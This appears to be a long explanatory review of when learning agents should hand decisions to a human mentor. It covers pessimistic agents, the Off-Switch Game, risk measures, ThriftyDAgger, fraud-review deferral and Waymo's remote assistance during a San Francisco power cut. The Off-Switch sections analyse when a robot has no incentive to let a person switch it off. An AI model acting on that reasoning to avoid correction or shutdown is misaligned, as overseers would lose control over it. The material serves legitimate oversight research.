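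Kosoy's earlier guarantee is stronger but covers only a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's long-run reward approaches the best possible, even if the mentor's doesn't.

### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may not always be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only act or do nothing. Doing nothing has a reward of 0, while acting has a reward of at most 1 but can be arbitrarily harmful. They assume acting is beneficial for one typical input and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less typical.

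The agent draws a trusted region around the typical input, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, N, or about 14 for a million rounds. It always abstains outside this region. Inside, it divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful on average. The agent therefore learns by trial only where the gradual-change assumption limits how bad a mistake can be.

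Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss if very unusual inputs are common enough. But when every input is far from the typical one, no agent can guarantee that its average shortfall goes to zero, because an agent that abstains learns nothing about what acting would have done.

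An agent with a mentor can learn from the mentor's answers and gradually handle more cases alone. An agent without a mentor also needs a harmless default, and abstaining may not be one. If a pharmacy agent abstains from renewing a heart medicine, the patient may go without it, which can be as dangerous as a wrong renewal.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter use disagreement between *world-models* instead of distance between cases. Each world-model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible world-models and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It scores each plan by its worst result among those models and picks the plan with the highest score.

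Suppose β is 95% and there are three models. The values run from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Model 1 (90%) | Model 2 (7%) | Model 3 (3%) | Average | Worst of models 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

An agent that maximized the average would choose the new plan. The first two models already cover 97%, so this agent leaves out model 3 and chooses the familiar plan.

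An agent that judges plans by their worst-case value would rarely try anything new by itself, so it needs the mentor to show it better options. It asks the mentor to take over when the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It estimates the mentor's value from one sampled world-model and one sampled model of the mentor. If the mentor's value is 0.80, the agent's worst-case value is 0.60, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 0.20/2, or 10%. It also asks whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

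As the agent gains experience, its remaining models make more similar predictions about the results of its own plans, and it learns which of the mentor's actions are worth copying. Its worst-case value rises to match the mentor's, so it asks less often. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run its plans are at least as good as the mentor's, but they give no limit on how long this takes or how many questions it needs.

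The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The proof works like this:

1. Take any event that hasn't happened yet. Imagine a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever.
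2. Until the event happens, the imagined model predicts everything as well as the true one, so experience can't count against it.
3. If β is high enough, the agent includes the imagined model among those it considers. Any plan whose next action causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses another plan, or asks the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

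Nobody has to specify in advance which events would be bad, as long as the events are simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The probability that the agent causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the imagined model. If w is 0.001, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999%. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first raises the probability of the true model, which also raises the probability of the imagined one. If w reaches 0.05, a β of 99.95% is enough.

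No computer can run this agent in a complex world, because it would have to keep track of too many models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar safety result for an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its models leave it too uncertain. It also proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to its best mentor goes to zero, but leaves computable versions to later work.

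### An upper limit on ignorance

Distance from past cases and disagreement between world-models both measure a lack of knowledge, so these are epistemic rules. But neither requires an exact split between A and E. If loss is the probability of a catastrophe and the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar case, local generalization sets a limit on the gain from handing over:

T − M ≤ L × distance.

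Irreducible risk cancels out of this comparison. If a medicine causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000 no matter who approves it, that risk is part of both T and M. Cohen and Hutter's agent treats known odds in a similar way. If every model assigns the same odds to a gamble, the worst-case estimate is the same as the average one, so the gamble doesn't make the agent more pessimistic.

The limit can be too high, which leads to unnecessary questions, but it must not be too low, because that can lead to a catastrophe. Some epistemic estimates are therefore unsuitable, such as disagreement within an ensemble, which can fall to zero when no member knows the answer. Distance can fail in the same way if the agent measures it on the wrong features. For example, two CoinRun screens with the coin in different places could look almost identical to an agent whose features leave out the coin.

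A developer can run the distance rule without knowing L. But L appears in the guarantee, so without it the developer can't calculate how much risk the agent adds.

### Risks the mentor would also take

All the guarantees for agents with mentors depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing irreparable harm per round has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds, and an agent with no shortfall has the same chance. Over 10,000 rounds the guarantee becomes almost meaningless, because the mentor's chance is only 0.005% and even an agent that fails immediately has a shortfall of 0.005 percentage points.

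Under these rules, a risk the mentor would also take is not a reason to ask, however severe. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

A mentor who is safe when working alone may also be less safe when supervising an agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid some disasters only because causing them would take a complicated series of actions, and that people might not recognize such a series as dangerous if an agent attempted it. Their mentor therefore chooses actions instead of watching for trouble and stepping in. The problem can still arise if the mentor takes over partway through something the agent started. For example, a pharmacist might approve the last of seven changes to a patient's medicines because each looks normal by itself.

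The theorem about unprecedented events also has a gap, because once the mentor has caused an event, it no longer rules out the agent causing that event again.

### Similar cases with different risks

Local generalization fails if a small difference between two cases causes a large difference in risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would make the two cases look similar even though their risks differed. They respond that a better description would place the cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need this description itself as long as it can obtain the distance between them.

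This moves the difficulty into the distance measure. Suppose two patients' records match in 199 of 200 yes-or-no fields, and the remaining field shows that only one takes a drug that reacts dangerously with the requested medicine. If every field counts equally, these patients are as close as two who differ only in whether they want text-message reminders. To tell the pairs apart, the distance measure already has to reflect which differences are dangerous.

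The assumption is hard to avoid because, if every departure from the mentor's choice could be catastrophic even in familiar cases, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this in general while asking only rarely, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple family. The algorithm in the 2025 paper needs perfect distances, which the paper compares to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, an unsolved problem. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use.

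## High stakes with known odds: does irreducible risk call for a handover?

Familiar cases can be dangerous too. An agent may know the exact odds of a serious harm and still have to decide whether to take the risk. If the mentor would take the same risk, the guarantees that compare an agent with its mentor give the agent no reason to ask. But the mentor would often act differently or want a say in the decision.

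Suppose an action has a known 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 500 and is otherwise harmless. Its expected loss is 500/1,000 = 0.50, all of it aleatoric. Asking costs 0.05. Whether to ask depends on the mentor:

| Situation | T | M | Gain (T − M) | Gain minus cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor would take the same action | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 | act |
| Only the mentor can use a safe alternative that costs 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | hand over |
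| The agent can use the alternative too | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 | take the alternative without asking |
| The agent can use it, but doesn't know whether the mentor counts the harm as 500 or 50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | ask |

In the last row, the agent thinks both values are equally likely. The risky action has an expected loss of 0.50 if the value is 500 and 0.05 if it is 50, which averages 0.275, so without asking the agent should take the alternative at 0.25. If it asks, it still takes the alternative when the value is 500, but switches to the risky action when the value is 50. Asking therefore lowers the average expected loss by 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.15.

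The agent knows the probability of harm in every row, so it would never ask the mentor if it followed a rule of asking only when the odds are uncertain. It would ask in all four rows if the rule were to ask whenever the possible harm is large. Each rule gives the right decision in two of the four rows.

High stakes still matter, because the mentor doesn't have to reduce the probability of harm as much to justify a handover. If the harm is 500, the mentor must lower its probability by 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, to offset a handover penalty of 0.05. If the harm is 50,000, a reduction of 1 in a million is enough.

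### The Off-Switch Game

The uncertainty in the last row is about what the mentor wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with this kind of uncertainty. The robot is considering one action with value U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act and produce U, switch itself off and produce 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

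The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best other option:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

The first term is what the robot gains if it would otherwise have switched itself off and missed the good actions. The second is what it gains if it would otherwise have acted and taken the bad ones. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

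The formula gives the same answer as the last row of the table. Here the safe alternative takes the place of switching off, and U is the safe alternative's loss minus the risky action's loss. U is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 if the harm counts as 500, and 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 if it counts as 50. Δ is therefore the smaller of 0.5 × 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.25, which is 0.10.

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a rational person and does worse by deferring to one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

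Most mentors fall between these extremes. Suppose the mentor in the example makes the final decision and chooses the wrong option with probability q. Waiting is then worth

0.10 × (1 − q) − 0.125 × q = 0.10 − 0.225q.

After the cost of asking, the agent should wait only if q is below about 22%. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

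Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choice follows U. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

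A developer can make the robot defer more by making it less sure of what people want, but a robot that is less sure than the evidence justifies is less useful. The game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example, an agent should stop asking once the wait itself would reduce the payoff by more than 0.10.

### When the agent has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. These are the payoffs from running the code:

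| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks for approval but can't describe the code, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running it has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, with the person still refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

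Under the comparison rule, the assistant should ask with modern code but not with legacy code, even though it is equally unsure about the operating system in both cases. With legacy code, acting has an average payoff of +1 and asking has one of −0.5, because the person refuses when the code would have worked and agrees when it fails. With modern code, acting averages 0 and asking averages 2.5.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without reducing the payoff. When neither side does, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person knows only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. If the person knows the full version number, the assistant should ask about just one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises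 from 1 to 1.33. The person can then infer the type of code from being asked, and refuse only on the version where that code would crash.

If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can reject both bad combinations, and the average in the first game rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. An agent that can communicate everything it has observed can therefore always defer. But a little communication doesn't necessarily have this effect. In one of the paper's constructions, adding one possible message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

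An agent that wants approval for a 1 in 1,000 risk should therefore tell the mentor the odds, the size of the harm and the alternatives. Otherwise the mentor decides with less information than the agent has, which can raise M above T.

### Expected loss and the worst cases

Expected loss treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 as equivalent to a certain loss of 0.50. Many people would disagree, and a common way to give large losses more weight is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. An older measure, *value at risk*, gives only the loss at the edge of that share. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) points out that value at risk doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond that point are. In the example, 99.9% of outcomes involve no loss, so value at risk for the worst 10% is zero,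 while CVaR is 0.001 × 500/0.10 = 5.

The choice of measure can change the decision:

| Option | Expected loss | Average of the worst 10% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 in 1,000 risk | 0.50 | 5 | 50 |
| Accept a certain loss of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who minimizes expected loss would take the risk. Someone who minimizes either average of the worst cases would accept the certain loss.

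Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to earn reward while keeping a cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. Most methods limit the expected cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes an agent that has no cost in 90 of 100 attempts and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its average cost over the worst 10% of attempts, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 100.

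In tests of five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of attempts (the CVaR) was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The mean cost, which is the usual measure, was also over budget in most of these tests, so it would have revealed a problem. The exception was CPO, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

Stricter limits failed on tasks with many hazards because the agents stopped earning reward before their worst attempts came within the budget. On two simulated running tasks, though, several methods controlled the worst cases without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible when an agent can reliably succeed safely. When it can't, a mentor who knows a safer way to do the task could help more than further caution, although the study didn't include a mentor.

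CVaR changes the size of the losses, but the agent still has to compare acting with handing over. If the mentor would take the same risk, CVaR is 5 either way, and asking only adds to the loss. If the agent can choose the certain loss of 2 itself, it doesn't need a mentor.

CVaR also isn't additive across decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions with this risk, the expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.50 = 500. The average total in the worst 10% of such series is about 1,500, far less than 1,000 × 5 = 5,000, because the harm rarely happens more than a few times. Limiting CVaR for each decision may therefore make the agent much more cautious than applying the same standard to a whole day's work.

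### ThriftyDAgger: novelty and risk as separate triggers

A robot can be in a familiar situation and still be likely to fail. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a robot that learns by imitating a person and hands over control for either of two reasons:

- **Novelty.** An ensemble of policies trains on different random samples of the person's demonstrations. Novelty is the variance of the actions its members propose.
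- **Risk.** A network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, giving less credit to later success. Risk is 1 minus this estimate.

Novelty alone is enough to trigger a handover, so the risk estimate matters only in familiar states, where it is more reliable.

The developer chooses roughly how often each trigger should fire. If a trigger should fire on 1% of steps, its threshold is the 99th percentile of the values in states the robot has already visited. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This condition is stricter than the one for handing over, which makes interventions longer but less frequent.

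In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. With the 1% setting, novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues compared the method with versions that lacked one trigger. They also tested HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and decides when to step in, and two methods that hand over when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the person's.

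| Method | Successes without help (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Human actions per successful training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |
| Without the novelty trigger | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| Without the risk trigger | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 13.2 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 19.8 |

Both triggers seem to improve training. When a person was also available during the test, removing the novelty trigger led to eight more failures, and removing the risk trigger led to two more, which could be chance. The full method also received the most human actions per attempt, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because a robot trained on a similar amount of extra human data, collected without interventions, succeeded only 24 times in 100.

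In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best method, the averages were 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. ThriftyDAgger also handed over less often, 7.9 times on average compared with 10.0. In a separate test, a real surgical robot using ThriftyDAgger routed a cable around four pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

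The risk trigger is close to Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for failure, and neither accounts for differences in M. The trigger therefore doesn't show that irreducible risk calls for a handover. For example, it flags a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder. The robot may have encountered this before, but a person can free the ring, so M is much lower than T.

The risk score also leaves out how serious a failure is, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone counts for less than a 1 in 100 chance of dropping the ring.

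### Recent systems that hand over because of risk

Other systems also assess risk and uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a language model that reviews software agents' requests to use tools. The model adds up the risks of the tools and estimates its own uncertainty. A human security officer must approve the request if either number exceeds its threshold, so a high-risk request goes to a person even when the model is certain.

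In *UniIntervene* (2026), a robot whose risk score crosses a threshold first tries a recovery movement it has learned, and a person takes over only if that fails. This suits the third row of the opening table, where the agent has the safe alternative too. For self-driving vehicles, *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also combines graded adjustments by the vehicle with escalation to a person.

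Describing the stakes to a language model may not change when it escalates. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models made decisions on matters such as loans and content moderation, then chose whether to carry them out or escalate to a person. Describing the costs of errors and human labor in the prompt had no effect by itself, but it helped reasoning models when they also had extended time to think.

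Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study risk that builds up during a task. A coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the result can mislead it at the next step. They found that earlier errors helped predict later ones in records of coding agents and of a benchmark of multi-step tasks, although they call the analysis exploratory. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 may therefore understate the risk just after an error.

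They then trained a policy to decide when a person should take over in a simulated project. The policy's objective penalizes both large swings in the project's quality and the cost of the person's time. The person was in control 0.9% of the time when each error triggered others at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. The simulation assumes that human checking reduces only the errors triggered by earlier errors, not the background rate, so the person's share of the time rose with a risk that the person could reduce. The exact percentages depend on this assumption.

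### Reasons to hand over a known risk

The simplest reason for a handover is that the mentor has other options. A pharmacist may be able to call the doctor, order a blood test or suggest a different medicine. An agent that can't do these things lacks those options even if it knows the odds perfectly.

The "known" odds may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the only alternative to acting is a certain loss of 1. The expected loss from acting is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95, so the agent acts. A mentor who knows the true risk would choose the alternative when the risk is high, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Handing over reduces the expected loss by 0.40 because of epistemic uncertainty that the agent overlooked when it treated the odds as known.

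*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) shows how this can happen with a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, the system's failure predictors detected at least 99.3% of failures, but in physical models of vessels, the predicted risk also rose during successful runs and often passed the 50% warning threshold.

An agent that has the odds right still has a reason to ask its mentor, because its attitude to risk may differ from the mentor's. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models with 100 people on flying a drone, judging medical emergencies and investing. It warns that models' attitudes may differ from people's in ways that current safety checks miss. But the agent may need to ask only once. If the choice between 500 and 50 comes up 100 times and the mentor's answer stays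 the same, the first question is worth 100 × 0.10 = 10 and the later ones are worth nothing.

The mentor may also have authority that the agent lacks. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask what risks an AI system should take on other people's behalf, and warn of "responsibility gaps" in which nobody is accountable for the harm. If the agent asks for approval, the mentor can become responsible for the decision, even if they would choose the same action as the agent.

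The comparison rule can include authority by counting acting without permission as a loss. If this loss is 0.10, T in the first row of the table rises to 0.60 while M stays at 0.50, and the agent should ask. If the law or professional ethics requires permission, the agent has to ask regardless of the calculation. It also has to ask the right person, because a pharmacist's approval doesn't replace the patient's consent.

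An agent doesn't always have to ask for authority before each decision, since people can give permission in advance for a class of decisions. The fixed list of medicines in Doctronic's Utah pilot works this way. With such a list, an agent needs further permission only when a case falls outside the agreed limits.

### Reasons to act alone

If the mentor has no better option, approval leaves the odds unchanged and may give the false impression that someone has reduced the risk.

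Waiting can also cancel the gain. In the second row of the table, the mentor's alternative is worth 0.25. If asking subtracts 0.05 and each minute of delay subtracts 0.01, a 20-minute wait leaves no gain. Yan and colleagues note that errors can accumulate before anyone detects them. Takeovers in their model happen after a random delay, and they say that critical incidents may need an immediate override instead. An agent that may face emergencies therefore needs a safe action to take while it waits.

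Frequent interruptions wear down the mentor's attention. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on a supervisor as

number of handovers × (time to switch + time spent helping).

If switching takes as long as five steps of work, 30 steps of help from the supervisor have a burden of 40 when split into two handovers of 15 steps each, and 180 when split into 30 handovers of one step each. In the user study, SafeDAgger handed over 22.1 times on average, almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger, and participants reported more frustration.

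Tired mentors may also make more mistakes. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may read the next one less carefully. In the example of the agent that doesn't know how its mentor values the harm, asking is worthwhile only if the mentor chooses wrongly less than about 22% of the time. If fatigue pushes the error rate above that, the agent should stop asking and take the safe alternative.

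## Mentors with limited time: fraud review and driverless taxis

The pharmacy examples used a fixed penalty of 0.05 per question, however many questions the pharmacist already had. But a mentor can answer only a limited number of questions an hour, and each new one makes the others wait. Earlier research on deferral neglected this limit, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024).

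Delays grow long before a mentor runs out of time. Take one operator who needs two minutes per answer on average and so can give 30 answers an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, answer times follow an exponential distribution, and the average time from request to answer is

1 / (30 − requests per hour) hours.

That is 4 minutes at 15 requests an hour, 20 minutes at 27 and 60 minutes at 29. The cost of asking, c, therefore depends on how many other agents are asking.

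### The budgeted rule

Suppose a mentor has time for k out of n cases. If the agent acts on all of them, the total expected loss is the sum of the T values. Handing over case i changes that total by −(Tᵢ − Mᵢ − c), so the total is

Σ Tᵢ − Σ (over the cases handed over) (Tᵢ − Mᵢ − c).

The agent can change only the second sum. It should hand over the k cases with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is below c. If it handed over a case with a smaller gain instead, swapping the two would reduce the loss. The rule is therefore

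hand over when **T − M > c + λ**,

where λ is the net gain, T − M − c, of the best case that the mentor has no time for, or zero if no such case is worth handing over. One more slot in the mentor's day would reduce the total loss by exactly λ, so λ is the price of the mentor's time.

If the pharmacist can take only one of the four requests, the agent should hand over request 3, where the net gain is 0.21. Time for a second request would be worth 0.15, the net gain from request 2. The total loss is 0.85, compared with 0.91 if the agent hands over the request with the highest E instead.

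An extra mentor slot becomes more valuable as the number of requests grows, even if the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose that out of every 100 requests, ten have a net gain of 0.30, twenty have a net gain of 0.10 and the rest aren't worth asking about. With 30 slots, an extra slot is worth 0 when 100 requests arrive, 0.10 when 300 arrive and 0.30 when 400 arrive.

Selective prediction with fixed coverage also hands over a fixed share of cases, but it ranks them by T alone. When some handovers take longer than others, the agent should rank cases roughly by net gain per minute. When cases arrive one at a time, the agent has to set λ from a forecast of how many more will come.

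### Fraud review when the data change

In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) combine a limit on reviewers' time with a switch between deference rules. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should determine which rule to use, because learned deferral can fail on cases unlike its training data. Pearson's master's thesis (2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail, but its numbers may differ from the published ones.

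The thesis uses a synthetic version of a bank's records, with a million account applications over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. A screening model flags about 29,000 applications, 12% of them fraudulent. The agent and up to five reviewers then decide which flagged applications to reject. Accepting a fraudulent application counts as a loss of 1, and rejecting a legitimate one counts as a loss of 0.056.

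The switch works as follows:

1. For each class, fraudulent and legitimate, a model estimates how densely past applications cluster around the new one.
2. Conformal calibration, as in KnowNo, sets a cutoff for each class that a chosen share of its past members, such as 95%, pass.
3. The prediction set for a new application contains every class whose cutoff it passes.
4. If the set is empty, the application resembles neither class, and a reviewer has to decide. The reviewer with the best average record comes first.
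5. Otherwise, learned deferral estimates who is most likely to be right.

An ambiguous application that resembles both classes stays with learned deferral, whereas KnowNo's robot would ask about it.

To respect the reviewers' limits, an optimization program assigns applications in batches, maximizing the sum of the estimated chances of a correct decision while giving each reviewer exactly their quota. This extends an earlier method. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested that method with nine simulated fraud analysts. Because reviewers must fill their quotas, on a quiet day they may receive cases that the agent handles better.

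Pearson also tried a gradual version, in which the agent's confidence falls as an application becomes less familiar, and the estimate of each reviewer's accuracy moves towards that reviewer's average. For example, if the learned estimate is 95%, the average is 80% and the familiarity score is 0.1 out of 1, the blended estimate is about 82%.

### Results of the fraud experiment

The test used applications from the last month, with random noise added to the features of 20% of them. Five simulated reviewers took 40% of the cases. The table gives the loss per 100 flagged applications, averaged over five runs:

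| Noise | Switch | Gradual version | Learned deferral alone | Novelty alone | Random handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low, all features | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all features | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all features | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

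The switch reduced the loss by 18% compared with learned deferral alone when noise was high, but made no clear difference when only the numerical features were noisy.

Pearson tested 500 combinations of noise, reviewers and data. With milder noise and reviewers who took 40% or 50% of cases, learned deferral did better than deferral based on novelty alone about 94% of the time. With medium or high noise, novelty alone did better about 78% of the time. This supports switching between the two rules, since neither was better in all conditions.

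The best methods in the table lose roughly as much as rejecting every flagged application, which would lose about 88 × 0.056 = 4.9 per 100, depending on the fraud rate in the test month. This is because Pearson derived the loss of 0.056 from the screening threshold, so any application suspicious enough to flag is worth rejecting if the screening score is accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the deference rules compare than about whether the bank needs reviewers.

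It also doesn't test whether people do better than the model on unfamiliar cases, because a formula sets the simulated reviewers' skill. Pearson expects people to do better, since they can adapt and use information the model lacks, but real reviewers could be as lost as the pharmacist in request 4.

### What the switch needs from an epistemic estimate

An agent that asks whenever E is above 0.05 needs an accurate estimate of E, in units of loss, for each input. Pearson's switch only needs density estimates that put cases in roughly the right order, even if they are far from the true densities. Calibration then sets the cutoff.

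Mistakes in individual cases also tend to do less damage. If the switch wrongly treats a familiar application as new, this uses one review slot, but a generally good reviewer decides the case. If the switch misses an unfamiliar application, learned deferral handles it, as it would without the switch.

An empty set is a weak signal for a single application, but the number of empty sets can also reveal a change in the whole batch. With a 95% cutoff, at most about 50 of 1,000 ordinary applications should have an empty set, give or take 7. If 100 do, the data have almost certainly changed, even though about half of those 100 may be ordinary cases. Pearson's program uses this number to reserve more of the reviewers' time for unfamiliar applications.

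The density model would still miss a change in any feature it leaves out, as the CoinRun agent missed the moved coin. Reviewers also need enough time for the new cases. In the main test, they could review twice as many applications as the noise had altered, but they may not have that margin if a change affects most cases at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo (2026), told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were working in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

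Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these mentors don't steer the car, and its software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

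By Waymo's account, the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, but these include stops caused by traffic and other drivers, so the number doesn't measure how often a car was waiting for confirmation.

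City officials describe a worse evening. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems began "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

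CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the cellular network failed, but Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. In either case, a car that waits for an answer gets stuck.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and said afterwards that it was adjusting them to its current scale. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes are specific to power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco reported that in July 2026 the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July.

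### When every car asks at once

A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm a fleet's mentors. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 40 operators each take two minutes to answer a request, so together they can give 40 × 30 = 1,200 answers an hour.

| Requests per car per hour | Total requests | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 88% |

In practice, a waiting car doesn't ask again. The operators can answer each car once every 50 minutes, so a car that asks after every 6 minutes of driving stands still for the other 44, or 88% of the time.

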